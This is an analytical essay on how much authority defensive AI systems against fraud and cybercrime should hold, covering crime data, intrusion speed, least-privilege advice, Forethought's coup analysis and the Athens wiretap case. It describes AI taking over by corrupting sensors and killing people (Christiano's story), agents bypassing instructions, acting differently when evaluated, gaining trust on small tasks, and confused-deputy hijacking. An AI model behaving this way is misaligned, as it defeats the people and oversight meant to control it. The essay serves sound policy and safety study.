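# Limiting the authority of AI systems that defend against AI-enabled crime

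## AI-enabled crime and the powers given to defensive AI

Defensive AI is any AI system that detects, blocks or responds to crime or disorder. In a bank, it may score each payment for signs of fraud and hold the suspicious ones. In a police force, it may compare faces with a watchlist or propose where to send patrols. Software has done parts of this work for decades, usually with a person taking any step that could hurt someone. That arrangement is harder to maintain now that criminals also use AI, because an automated attack can be over before a person has read the alert.

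Giving AI more of the response to crime creates a risk of abuse, because a system that can freeze a thief's account can just as easily freeze an opposition party's. An AI system's "AI privilege" is what it is technically able and permitted to do without further approval. People disagree about how much AI privilege defensive systems should have. Much of the disagreement is about whether limits on a system's authority prevent abuse and how much crime those limits let through.

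### What AI has changed in crime

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-linked complaints for the first time in 2025. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. They made up about 2 percent of all complaints and 4 percent of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. The average loss per AI-linked complaint was about $40,000, roughly double the average across all complaints. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-linked losses. People aged 60 or over lost $352 million to AI-linked crime.

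These numbers depend on what victims noticed and wrote down. The FBI considers the count low because investment scams of every kind took more than $8.6 billion, and it believes many of those victims did not realize how far AI was involved. A complaint that mentions AI also does not show that the scam succeeded because of AI, since a handwritten script might also have worked. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates in *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) that AI-enabled fraud took $6.3 billion. Its estimates for AI-enabled fraud and for all online crime are both about seven times the FBI's figures, so it seems to have adjusted for victims who never complained, but not for those who complained without noticing the AI.

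The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, recorded about $16 billion in reported fraud losses for 2025, the highest on record and about 25 percent above 2024. Imposter scams, in which the criminal poses as a bank, a company or a government office, accounted for $3.5 billion of that. But a study by the research firm Javelin found that combined US fraud and scam losses fell by $9 billion in 2025, to $38 billion (Biometric Update, *Study finds AI fraud losses decline, but the risks are growing*). Mastercard, TransUnion and other financial companies supported the study. Javelin's lead analyst thinks that scammers are now stealing information to use later, and the number of people in whose names criminals opened new accounts did rise by 31 percent. Better defenses at banks would also explain the drop. It is therefore unclear from the loss totals how much crime AI has added.

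The evidence about how the crimes work is firmer. *AI is supercharging money scams*, an article by a finance professor in Samoa News, reports that cloning a voice takes only a few seconds of recorded speech and cheap software. Listeners in one study recognized an AI-generated voice only about 60 percent of the time. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup wired about $25 million to criminals after a video meeting in which the chief financial officer and several colleagues were deepfakes. AI also removes the limit that labor used to put on fraud, since investment scammers who once had to type every conversation can now generate thousands of different ones. INTERPOL (2026), the international police organization, estimates that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional fraud, and warns that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can plan and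 run a whole fraud campaign.

Intrusion into computer systems has changed in a similar way. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 targets. Fortune (2025) reported that the group had used AI to carry out the attacks, not only to advise on them. Less than a year later the method had spread to criminals and lone operators. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one intruder who went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Another took login tokens for more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic picked these cases because they were unusual, so they show what is possible but are weak evidence about the typical attack. Its analysis of 832 accounts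 it had banned for cyber misuse is more representative of the people it catches. Anthropic found that the most dangerous of these users stood out by how well they orchestrated AI, and no longer by technical skill.

Governments worry about attacks on banks as well as on their customers. Axios' *AI's threat to your money* reports that the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street's leaders to a meeting on AI attacks against bank systems when Anthropic began a restricted release of Mythos, a model that the company said could cripple parts of the internet.

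### Four powers of a defensive system

Giving a defensive AI system more authority can mean letting it access data, interpret the data, act on its interpretation, or change its own rules. An institution can grant some of these powers and withhold the rest.

A 2025 fraud case handled by people shows what the first three powers involve. In March, a home buyer in Missouri followed instructions in a fraudulent email and wired more than $1.3 million to an account chosen by a criminal. An FBI team asked the bank to freeze it. In April, a city government office in Oregon reported that it had sent over $6 million to a fraudulent account, and the team searched its records and found it was the same account. The team was using the power to see when it made that search. A defensive AI at a bank would do the equivalent continuously, across payment histories, devices and recipient accounts. The comparable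 power in public order is access to surveillance records. Anthropic found that a user working within China's local security apparatus had used Claude to query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. The wider operation looked for citizens likely to file official grievances, so that officials could intercept them first.

Judging means turning the data into a conclusion about a person or a payment. In the Oregon case, the banks concluded that the wire instructions were not genuine. The Missouri case was harder to judge because the owner of the mule account, which investigators define as one that receives stolen money and passes it on, was also a victim. A scammer had told the owner to forward $1 million to Hong Kong. A system that labeled the owner a thief would have produced a false positive, wrongly flagging a legitimate person. In the policing of dissent,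 a second Chinese user had Claude write reports, with a single prompt for the whole task, that assigned enforcement categories to named individuals.

A defensive AI can do more good and more harm when it has the authority to act. Over 2025 the FBI team made freeze requests in 3,900 incidents, covering $1.16 billion of attempted theft, and banks froze $679 million, or 58 percent. They could not freeze the remaining $485 million, and the process began only after someone had complained. Speed matters more as account takeovers grow, because a thief inside one account can send 50 or more transfers to different banks at once. An AI with authority to act would place the holds itself, within seconds. UK banks have a clear reason to want that, because since late 2024 they have had to reimburse most scam victims. In a city, the same kind of authority would let a system send drones to a gathering or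 close a metro station without a dispatcher's approval. Claude did not have this authority in the Chinese cases. It produced the reports, and officials did the intercepting.

The power to change its own rules is the least visible power a defensive AI can have, and may be the most consequential. A fraud system with this power could lower the score at which it holds a payment after a surge in mule accounts. A public-order system could add a new kind of meeting to its watchlist. Defenders have a serious reason to want this flexibility, because attackers can adapt quickly. One Russian espionage group that Anthropic investigated had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, then rewrite the code until it went undetected. A defense that waits for a monthly committee to approve each new rule will be too slow against attackers who adapt this way. But a system that can rewrite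 its rules can also expand its other powers. If its operators allowed it to hold payments above $10,000 and it can edit that threshold, they have in effect allowed it to hold any payment. Its blast radius, meaning the most harm it could do with its access before someone stops it, becomes very hard to estimate.

### How a defense becomes a takeover lever

A takeover lever is a system whose powers would help whoever controls it seize or keep control of institutions. A national system that can freeze accounts, invalidate identities and direct police would be one, even if its designers had only fraud and riots in mind, but a program that flags odd card payments at one shop is not. A defense can become a lever because an insider or official misuses it, an intruder captures it, or the model itself misbehaves.

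Misuse by officials is the best-documented risk. In Mali, Anthropic found that a subscriber, probably a consultant to the state intelligence service, had used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards across all three national mobile operators. Malian law requires a court order for some of the records involved, but the subscriber had the warrant check removed from the component that writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban did not affect the platform, which runs on local computers with a local model. In Iran, two units tied to the security services recorded their surveillance in a shared system, with files on people's beliefs, criminal records and social media accounts. The units also vetted candidates for official posts, which brings surveillance close to control over who governs. Both states built these systems for surveillance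 from the start, but fraud and public-order systems need the same components: identity records, links between people, and a place to record what officials should do about them.

An intruder who captures a system can use the powers it already has, without building anything new. The Russian group that kept rewriting its malware also found flaws in camera-streaming services and used them to watch victims' live feeds. In a North African country, it took over the central account server of a government technology authority and copied more than 300,000 national identity records. Anthropic describes spying and theft, but no attempt to lock anyone out. If that server had also controlled a program for freezing bank accounts, the group might have been able to freeze them.

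The remaining possibility is that the model itself uses its access for purposes its owners never chose, without anyone stealing or abusing the system. The best-known account of how defensive AI could lead to this is fictional.

### Christiano's story and its darker variant

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote a short scenario about a society that does many things right. AI systems take over factories, investment, construction and the design of other AI systems. People can no longer follow the reasoning behind a factory plan or an investment, so they judge by results. In two embarrassing early failures, an AI adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and an automated factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. People respond sensibly by adding sensors, auditing the auditors and penalizing any deception discovered later.

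Then drones become able to commit crimes that nobody can trace to a legally responsible person. Every city now needs automated defenses, because drones come to steal, kidnap and extort wherever the defenses are missing or sloppy. New regulations make attacks traceable, and crime declines. Hardly anyone understands how the regulations or the surveillance behind them work. People know that they are safe, and that there are many more cameras and some complicated bookkeeping. Automated regulators and automated law enforcement keep upgrading the arrangement until no human can understand it.

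The flaw is that the machines have learned to aim for a world in which no problems are reported, because their training rewarded that. For a long time, the surest way to achieve it is to prevent problems. Eventually the machines can achieve it more completely by taking over the reporting. They corrupt the sensors, seize the data centers and stop or kill the people who try to intervene. The systems meant to prevent anyone from raising a private army don't raise an alarm, because they are run by AI with the same aim.

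The story's strength as an argument about defensive AI is that each grant of authority answers a real threat and visibly works. By the end, the defenses hold all four powers, including the power to revise their own rules. People can then only check whether the reports look good, a test that a system controlling the reports will pass. Christiano did not offer the story as a forecast. In it, alignment is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than Christiano expected, each at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile of the possibilities. The story shows that such a path is coherent, but it is not by itself a reason to think the path likely.

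Christiano also briefly mentioned a different path, in which society is less competent than in the main story. AI would commit widespread fraud and theft much earlier, and the mechanisms for correcting the situation would break down as civilization collapsed. He did not elaborate, but banks might be unable to tell customers from imitations, and police might fall so far behind on complaints that victims would stop filing them. The Javelin study found that many consumers now hesitate to respond to real fraud alerts from their own banks because so many fake ones imitate them, which may be a small sign of this kind of decay.

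In the main story, people come to ruin by giving defensive AI too much authority that they cannot check, whereas in the variant they may do so because their defenses were too weak or too slow. Requiring defensive AI to wait for human approval lowers the first risk but could raise the second.

### Six ways to limit the authority

Least privilege gives each person or program only the access needed for its current task. Separation of duties splits a sensitive action so that no single party can both propose and approve it. A human-held key is a cryptographic or physical credential that an action requires and that a person keeps out of the AI's reach. A reversible action is one that someone can undo within a stated time, restoring the affected person to their earlier position. A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Federated verification checks identities or transactions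 through many separate bodies that share limited signals, with no central database or decision-maker.

Designers have to weigh how much crime-fighting ability each limit gives up against the protection it brings. A human-held key delays every use of a power, which may not matter when the decision is whether to suspend a company's license but matters a great deal when 50 transfers are leaving an account at once. A sunset clause does not slow the system while the power lasts, but it may remove a working defense while criminals are still active. Federated verification may miss a pattern that only someone with all the records could see. The harms that a limit might prevent include takeovers, which are rare and hard to count, and far more ordinary errors, such as a machine mistaking a family's account for a money mule's and leaving the family unable to pay its rent.

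## The case for giving defensive AI broad and fast authority

Some people who defend banks and networks think defensive AI will lose to attackers if it must wait for permission to act. They argue that attackers' AI works faster than a person can follow, and that stolen money can cross several banks in minutes. People who review alerts cannot keep up, and each bank or agency sees only its own part of a scheme. They conclude that a system with broad access to data and the authority to act immediately would prevent the most harm.

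Few people defend every step of this case. Officials mostly ask for speed, fraud specialists for a wider view, and vendors for the autonomous software they sell. Cliff de Wit, an executive at the technology company Accelera Digital Group, argues bluntly for autonomy in ITWeb's *Why CISOs can no longer fight AI-powered threats with human speed alone*, an article for heads of corporate security: "Human analysts simply cannot keep pace with AI-powered adversaries anymore." De Wit thinks the only workable defense is autonomous AI agents that are as fast as the attackers. Jonathan Gould, who supervises US national banks as Comptroller of the Currency, was more restrained. He told Scripps News that banks had spent months strengthening their defenses and using AI against hostile AI agents.

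### How fast attacks move

The best-measured part of the argument is how quickly intruders spread through a network. Security companies track "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access to a network and the first move to another machine. After that move, disconnecting the first machine no longer ends the attack. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells network defenses, put the average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest at 27 seconds. Salivio (2026) reported in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* that the average was 65 percent faster than the year before and that one intruder began copying data out within four minutes. These figures cover criminal intrusions in general, so they do not show how much AI contributed.

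More direct evidence comes from a November 2026 FBI alert about ARTEX, an open-source program that AI agents use to plan and carry out intrusions. Attackers have used it since August against banks, government agencies and health care organizations, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. Some gained administrator-level access less than three hours after choosing a target, though these were the fastest cases, not the average, according to IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks*. CrowdStrike found that one Chinese group had used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. In another campaign, criminals stole access keys to commercial AI models and used the stolen computing power to hunt for more keys.

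A December 2026 result from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows how capable such agents could become. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took control of the network's research section in every completed run, with no human help. The newer of the two, GPT-6.2 Astra, needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. An older OpenAI model failed every time. Progress had been quick. In AISI's tests in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a smaller, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

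AISI called the new result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and a larger budget or a human guide might well improve on it. But the test favored the attacker in other ways, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defense agency, cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Even so, the NCSC's deputy technology chief thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some share of UK company networks on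 their own, and expects models that anyone can download to reach similar ability during 2027.

A security team on duty, however, would have had time to notice a 15-hour attack and respond. Zero Energy shows that skilled intrusion has become cheap. At $168 a run, a thousand attempts would cost $168,000, and few organizations could have a person follow each one. The AISI result mainly supports automating the defense because there may be so many attacks, while the case for acting within seconds rests more on breakout times.

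Neither finding establishes how much authority the defense needs. The NCSC found that recent AI-assisted attacks exploited known weaknesses, as IBTimes UK reported in *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. South Korean financial institutions that lost data to ARTEX users lacked basic protections such as a second login step. Organizations can fix such weaknesses without giving an AI system any power to act. But in AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, AISI and the NCSC propose using AI to automate the response to attacks, as well as to detect them and strengthen systems beforehand.

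### Stolen money and slow reviewers

There is less evidence on how quickly thieves move stolen money. Amitai, who runs fraud products at the payments company Bottomline, argues in *Banks and AI* that real-time and cross-border payments have exposed weaknesses in traditional financial controls, but gives no measured times. Moving money through several mule accounts could plausibly take only minutes, because an instant payment arrives within seconds and whoever controls the receiving account can forward it immediately.

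The FBI's freeze requests suggest that stolen money does not always move too fast to be stopped after a complaint, since banks caught more than half of the money involved. But the FBI team made requests in fewer than 1 in 200 of the cases reported to it, and victims may have noticed those thefts early. An automatic hold might also have saved some of the money that the banks missed.

Human review is also slow when many cases arrive at once. If a thief sends 50 transfers at once, a reviewer who takes five minutes on each will need more than four hours, and more reviewers help only if they are already on duty. De Wit's article cites a Google Cloud report in which 82 percent of analysts in security centers feared they were missing real threats because they had too many alerts, though this figure measures worry rather than missed attacks. The case for fast authority also depends on reviewers adding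 little accuracy, because the delay is worthwhile if they often catch wrongful freezes.

Some banks already put security ahead of keeping services running. Daniele Tonella, chief technology officer of the Dutch bank ING, said in December 2026 that the bank turns systems down "at the first smell of something not being exactly right". Tonella considers an intrusion worse than a few lost hours of service, according to PYMNTS's *ING Warns of Massive Acceleration in AI Attacks on Banks* (2026). The French bank BRED shut down its online banking and mobile app after an attack on December 1 and gradually restored access on December 3, Khaleej Times reported in *AI cyberattacks threaten global banking networks with unprecedented fraud* (2026).

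The best argument for giving defensive AI fast authority may be that acting faster can also mean acting more narrowly. When the UK's Department for Work and Pensions found intruders in November 2026, it took its main online services offline. Trevor Dearing of the security company Illumio praised the decision in ITPro's *DWP cyber attack*, but called such shutdowns a symptom of limited containment. If defenders cannot tell how far an attacker has moved, the only safe option is to shut everything down. A system with authority to isolate a single machine within seconds might have spared everyone else the outage. Similarly, a bank that can hold one suspicious payment need not close its app. The argument is weaker when the system freezes a person's whole account, because that person alone suffers from any mistake, and it matters a great deal how quickly the bank can correct it.

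### Defenders who each see one part

A single scam can hit several banks, payment networks and countries at once. Amitai points out that a bank whose fraud model learns only from its own customers may react to a pattern months after another bank identified it. The Missouri and Oregon thefts show the problem on a small scale, because only a team with both complaints could connect them. The FBI acknowledges in its 2026 cyber strategy that no single organization holds everything an investigation needs. It plans to use automated warnings to cut the time between detecting a threat and telling those at risk from days to hours, and then to minutes.

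Attackers may soon be better at pooling what they learn. The consulting firm BCG describes a scenario in which thousands of AI agents run romance scams from start to finish. The agents vary how they structure transfer requests, learn which ones a bank's detection system catches, and share the tactics that succeed. BCG estimates that such agents could cut the cost of running scams by 90 percent or more and at least double the number that succeed. This is a forecast from a firm that advises banks, and BCG wrote that models could not quite do this yet. But if the forecast is roughly right, a bank that learns only from its own cases will face many scam agents that share what they learn.

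Banks also share much of their technology. In TechRadar's *Banks need to rethink resilience for the speed of an AI attack*, the chief executive of the payments company RS2 cites an International Monetary Fund warning that AI helps attackers find flaws in software many institutions use, so failures that were once isolated can strike several at once. Someone watching only one of those institutions might mistake a systemic attack for a local fault.

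All of this supports sharing information widely, but does not by itself justify a single system that both holds the information and acts on it. Banks could exchange warnings quickly and each decide what to block, which is closer to the FBI's plan for automated warnings. Advocates of a single system have to show that it would catch substantially more fraud than separate banks sharing warnings. They also have to accept that the system would itself be shared technology, and that its failure would reach every bank at once.

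### A digital immune system

*To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025), an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, makes the fullest proposal for defensive AI across many sectors. Nouri argues that the United States has relied on two ways of preventing AI misuse and that both have gaps. Export controls on chips slow rivals but have also pushed China to build its own chips. Safeguards inside commercial models do nothing about open models, which anyone can copy and retrain. Nouri therefore wants to add AI that looks for attacks in progress and fights back.

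Nouri compares defensive AI to an immune system. Developers would train a model on large amounts of normal activity and on known attacks, so that it could flag unusual activity and try to contain it "before humans even know something is wrong". Banks already use models that flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds, and Nouri wants to extend the idea to other settings. At an electricity substation, a model could flag hidden code or odd voltages before equipment is damaged. In a laboratory that makes DNA to order, it could compare each requested sequence with a database of pathogen fragments and halt production at a match. On social media, it could flag coordinated bots before their posts spread. Nouri proposes funding the research through federal agencies and national laboratories, and helping small utilities, schools and local governments install the resulting systems.

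The substation and the laboratory are the easier cases, because normal voltage has a narrow range and a customer whose DNA order the system wrongly stops can wait for a person to review it. People's behavior is less regular. Someone who sells a house and moves the proceeds may never have made a similar payment, so a model trained on that person's history could classify it as theft. Immune systems make a similar mistake when they attack healthy tissue. Social media is the most troubling of Nouri's examples, because protesters also coordinate their posts, and a system that can stop bots before anyone notices them could do the same to a protest movement. Nouri's essay describes many specialized models, each built into the network it protects, rather than one central system. This would limit the damage any one model could do.

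### When weak defenses are the danger

The argument about crime also applies to AI safety, because stopping an AI system that had gone wrong would depend on human institutions. A court might order a company to shut the system down, a regulator might investigate it, or a bank might block the payments that keep its servers running. Each would need working computers, reliable records and staff who can tell a real instruction from a forged one. If crime and disorder weaken these institutions, they will be less able to stop a misbehaving AI, even if nobody gave it any authority. This is roughly what happens in Christiano's darker variant. On this view, refusing to give defensive AI more power is not necessarily the cautious choice.

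Some evidence supports the first links in that chain. Dharshan Shanthamurthy, who heads the payment security company SISA, warned in Financial Express' *AI gives hackers 'machine speed' attack capability, faster than banks can respond* that a loss of trust in payments spreads from one firm to whole economies. BCG also expects a surge in scams to erode confidence in the financial system. Both companies sell help against such attacks and are describing a future risk.

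The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions is a real case, and a more reassuring one. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI tools appeared to have enabled it, though the investigation was still open. For a time, people could not use online services for pensions and benefits. But the department kept doing its most important job. Officials reported in its *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* that regular payments had continued, and that the platform for Universal Credit, a benefit that millions receive, was back online. They also promised not to penalize anyone who missed an appointment because of the attack. The safety argument depends on attacks that are sustained, or that hit many institutions at once as the IMF fears, and that also damage the particular bodies that oversee AI, which nobody has yet shown happening.

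A more modest version of the argument is that granting some fast authority before a crisis may limit the total granted. BCG advises banks to prepare "fire breaks" for surges in fraud, with thresholds agreed in advance for holding transactions or restricting new accounts. A government without such rules would have to write them during a crisis, when it is likely to grant more power than it needs.

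### The reply to worries about misuse

People who favor broad authority generally accept that someone could misuse it, so they propose supervising the system closely while leaving its powers wide. Nouri wants a coalition of standards bodies, security agencies and companies to test defensive models before organizations rely on them. Nouri also recommends having specialists attack the models to find weaknesses, examining the models' suppliers, and running the models on networks that check every request, including those from inside. T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, told Scripps News that any AI that handles a customer's money needs clear limits, a way to stop it and a record of what it did. De Wit wants the agents to be "governed", with people setting the strategy.

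These measures would help more against intruders and faulty software than against the system's rightful owner. The person building the Malian surveillance platform had the warrant check removed, and testing the platform for break-ins would not have exposed that. A log of every action is useful only if someone outside the owner's control reads it and has the power to respond.

If human supervisors must approve every action, a defensive AI is no faster than they are, and if they review actions afterwards, they can correct an abuse but not prevent it. The FBI's Countershift campaign tells organizations to "defend at machine speed" and to decide beforehand who can act in an emergency, according to MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign*. The campaign also tells them to limit what AI tools can do and to require human approval for important decisions. An organization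 can follow all of this advice if the actions that must happen in seconds are also the less important ones. Cutting off a hijacked login for an hour probably qualifies, but freezing a company's payroll does not.

The Zero Energy result is also a problem for this reply. The models in that test tried to gain administrator control over part of a hardened network. A defensive AI with power over payments or identities would run on such a network, and an intruder who gained the same control might be able to direct the AI or erase its logs. As attackers improve, a fast defense becomes more necessary, but they could also do more damage by capturing it.

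## The case for narrow, divided and temporary authority

If capturing a fast defense gives an attacker more power, one remedy is to give the defense less power. Proponents want a defensive AI to have only the access its current task requires, to need someone else's agreement for dangerous actions, and to lose its access when the task ends. They object most to standing power, which a system keeps even when it is not using it. Under these limits, a bank's AI could still hold a suspicious payment, but it would not have a permanent ability to freeze any account it chose.

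Supporters have different dangers in mind. National cyber agencies worry mostly about intruders and about AI agents that behave unpredictably. Forethought, an organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, worries more about the officials who will control the agents. Some security researchers raised a similar concern about police wiretapping equipment years before anyone deployed AI agents.

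### Advice from six cyber agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) is joint advice from six government agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agencies tell organizations never to grant AI agents "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive.

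In one of their hypothetical examples, a company lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can now do everything the agent can. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent performed each action. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few privileges tricks a program with many into acting for them. Similarly, a criminal who cannot freeze a stranger's account might get the bank's anti-fraud AI to do it by sending that account a payment that looks stolen.

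The agencies warn that agents may bypass written instructions to reach a goal, and may behave differently when someone is evaluating them. An agent told to keep a server running, for example, might turn off security updates because they require a restart. The agencies therefore want limits that the agent cannot override. They recommend that developers use separate agents to read data, coordinate work and take action. Moderate-risk actions should require approval from several agents, and high-stakes actions should also require a person's approval. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs, and their credentials should expire when the job is done.

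Read literally, this advice would keep AI agents out of much of the work that defenders want them to do, because tasks such as freezing a family's bank account or disconnecting a hospital's computers are not low-risk. Yet the UK's NCSC, which helped write the advice, has joined AISI in proposing that AI automate parts of the response to attacks. The two positions are compatible if the automated responses are minor, or if organizations expand an agent's access in stages, as the six agencies suggest. The advice also deals mainly with agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, so it would not cover many of the older models that banks use to score payments.

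A harder problem is that the agencies do not estimate the harm their limits could cause. Until security practices mature, they want organizations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. A company that automates its purchasing can easily accept this because its paperwork would only be slower, but if a bank under attack responds less efficiently, its customers may lose their savings.

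### How far the agreement on least privilege goes

Support for least privilege extends well beyond these agencies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes it as one of the clearest areas of emerging consensus. The document came out of a May 2026 conference and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people at the leading AI companies. Its companion report on agents puts least privilege first among ten principles. It also says that an agent's limits should change with the task, and that raising them should require explicit authorization.

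Governments that compete over AI give similar advice. Singapore's technology regulator tells developers to limit the tools available to each agent, and China's industry ministry tells organizations not to let agents use administrator privileges. OpenAI has argued that agents should be unable to take some actions at all. But Bengio and colleagues note that least privilege is not yet an enforceable regulation. They also took some of their list of dangers from the six agencies' advice, so the agreement is less independent than it looks.

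They are more willing than the agencies to loosen the limits, and expect operators to relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This would suit a bank, which could let a fraud system hold $500 payments for a year before trusting it with $50,000 ones. However, a good record is weaker evidence if the agent behaves well only when it suspects a test, and a misaligned model would have reason to handle small payments well so that it would be trusted with larger ones.

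### Officials who can refuse

The advice on agents mostly assumes an organization that wants its AI to behave lawfully. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) deals with leaders who do not. It starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers to carry out orders and civil servants to process them, and any of these people may refuse, delay or tell a journalist. Forethought's July 2026 post, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, gives the example of South Korea in 2024, where several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis and probably prevented something worse.

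AI could remove this check without anyone planning a coup. A government might replace some of its staff with AI systems that follow instructions from the top, because they are cheaper and faster. If a leader gave an unlawful order years later, there would be nobody in those jobs to persuade. Forethought is most concerned about armies of autonomous weapons, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup. It also describes a danger closer to crime prevention. Governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labor would let a leader use them in full against selected opponents. Today, a minister who wanted to investigate every donor to a rival party would need hundreds of investigators, some of whom might object. A defensive AI with access to payment records might do it in an afternoon.

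Researchers call a model aligned if it reliably pursues the goals people intend, but those people may intend harm. As Forethought puts it, "even a perfectly aligned AI loyally serving a coup-staging principal is catastrophic". A misaligned model could also help a coup succeed and later take power from the people it helped. On this argument, progress in alignment does not remove the need to limit what any one person can do with an AI system.

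Forethought's proposals therefore divide authority among people. In 2025 Forethought recommended that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials or need their joint approval, and a court might be able to veto them. Governments would also buy critical systems from more than one AI developer, in case a developer had secretly made its models loyal to itself. The 2026 post adds measures for intelligence, surveillance and law enforcement. Agencies would log all their use of AI and keep the logs as official records, and software would report suspicious behavior to a court or a congressional committee. Whistleblowers in national security would be free to speak to Congress. In a national fraud system, this might mean that two separate bodies had to approve any mass freeze of accounts and that a court was told of each freeze immediately.

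Oversight by other branches of government would make it harder for a system's owner to remove a safeguard, as happened to the warrant check in Mali. Forethought thinks AI systems could in principle be easier to audit than people, since they create records automatically and reason in text that other software can scan. But Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which models' written reasoning did not always match how they had reached an answer, so a log of which accounts a system froze is better evidence than the system's explanation for freezing them.

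Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but replies that the leader could not change some of them alone, such as the terms of a contract with an AI company. It also thinks that many potential usurpers are opportunists who would act only if they happened to have an easy way to take control. The 2026 post also acknowledges that strict rules could slow a democracy's adoption of AI while its rivals move ahead, so it favors safeguards that take little away from what the systems can do. This position is more moderate than the six agencies' advice to stick to low-risk tasks.

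The argument about refusal has two further limits. Human officials are an unreliable check, and Forethought itself counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all carried out with human soldiers. A model trained to obey the law might sometimes refuse when a frightened clerk would not, and Forethought wants developers to train models this way. The argument also depends on how many people the AI replaces. When a bank's AI holds payments, many people can notice an abuse if staff still handle every complaint, but far fewer can if the AI answers the complaints too.

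Forethought and the supporters of fast authority want different rules, but both want them written before an emergency. BCG wants banks to settle their emergency thresholds before fraud surges. Forethought fears that war, disaster or unrest would lead heads of state to deploy AI under emergency powers with little oversight.

### Athens: a wiretap without its audit system

In three cases that predate AI agents, a system built for protection or policing caused harm or helped someone else cause it. The earliest began in August 2004, shortly before the Athens Olympics, when intruders installed hidden software in Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges. The software copied the calls of about 100 people to mobile phones that the intruders controlled. The targets included the prime minister, the ministers of defense and foreign affairs, and members of civil rights groups.

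In *The Athens Affair*, Prevelakis and Spinellis used testimony to the Greek parliament to reconstruct how the intruders tapped calls on Vodafone's network. The exchanges, made by Ericsson, had a component that could duplicate any call passing through them, so that police with a warrant could listen. Ericsson sold a separate program in which operators entered each tap request, so that an audit could compare the requests with the taps actually running. Vodafone had not bought this program, but a software upgrade in early 2003 had installed the tapping component. The exchanges could therefore tap calls, although Vodafone lacked the normal means of ordering or auditing a tap.

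The intruders modified 29 blocks of the exchange's code to start taps directly. They kept the list of targets in a hidden part of its memory and could switch off its activity log. Nobody noticed until January 2005, when one of the intruders' updates stopped some text messages from arriving. Vodafone then removed the software before the police could trace the listening phones, and later lost or destroyed records that might have shown who had access. The intruders' identity remains unknown.

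The simplest way to apply least privilege would have been to leave out the tapping component until Vodafone needed it. The intruders would then have had to write their own code for copying calls, which they might have managed, since they wrote the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of code for an obscure type of machine. Buying the management program might not have been enough either, because the intruders' software avoided the official list of taps that an audit would have checked. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend monitoring the exchange from a separate computer that runs its own software, which an intruder in the exchange could not alter. *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, by Spinellis, summarizes a broader lesson drawn by security researchers Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin, that interception tools built into a network become inviting targets for abuse.

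### Salt Typhoon: one account for 100,000 routers

The second case looks like Athens repeated on a much larger scale. In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into American telephone and internet companies. The group reached about 80 providers in the United States and abroad, and the communications of some 150 prominent people, according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). The FBI and CISA (2024) confirmed that the intruders had stolen customers' call records and copied information subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. A US law from the 1990s requires phone companies to build their networks so that police can carry out such orders. Senator Ron Wyden wrote to the government that wiretapping capabilities are an "irresistible target for hackers and spies".

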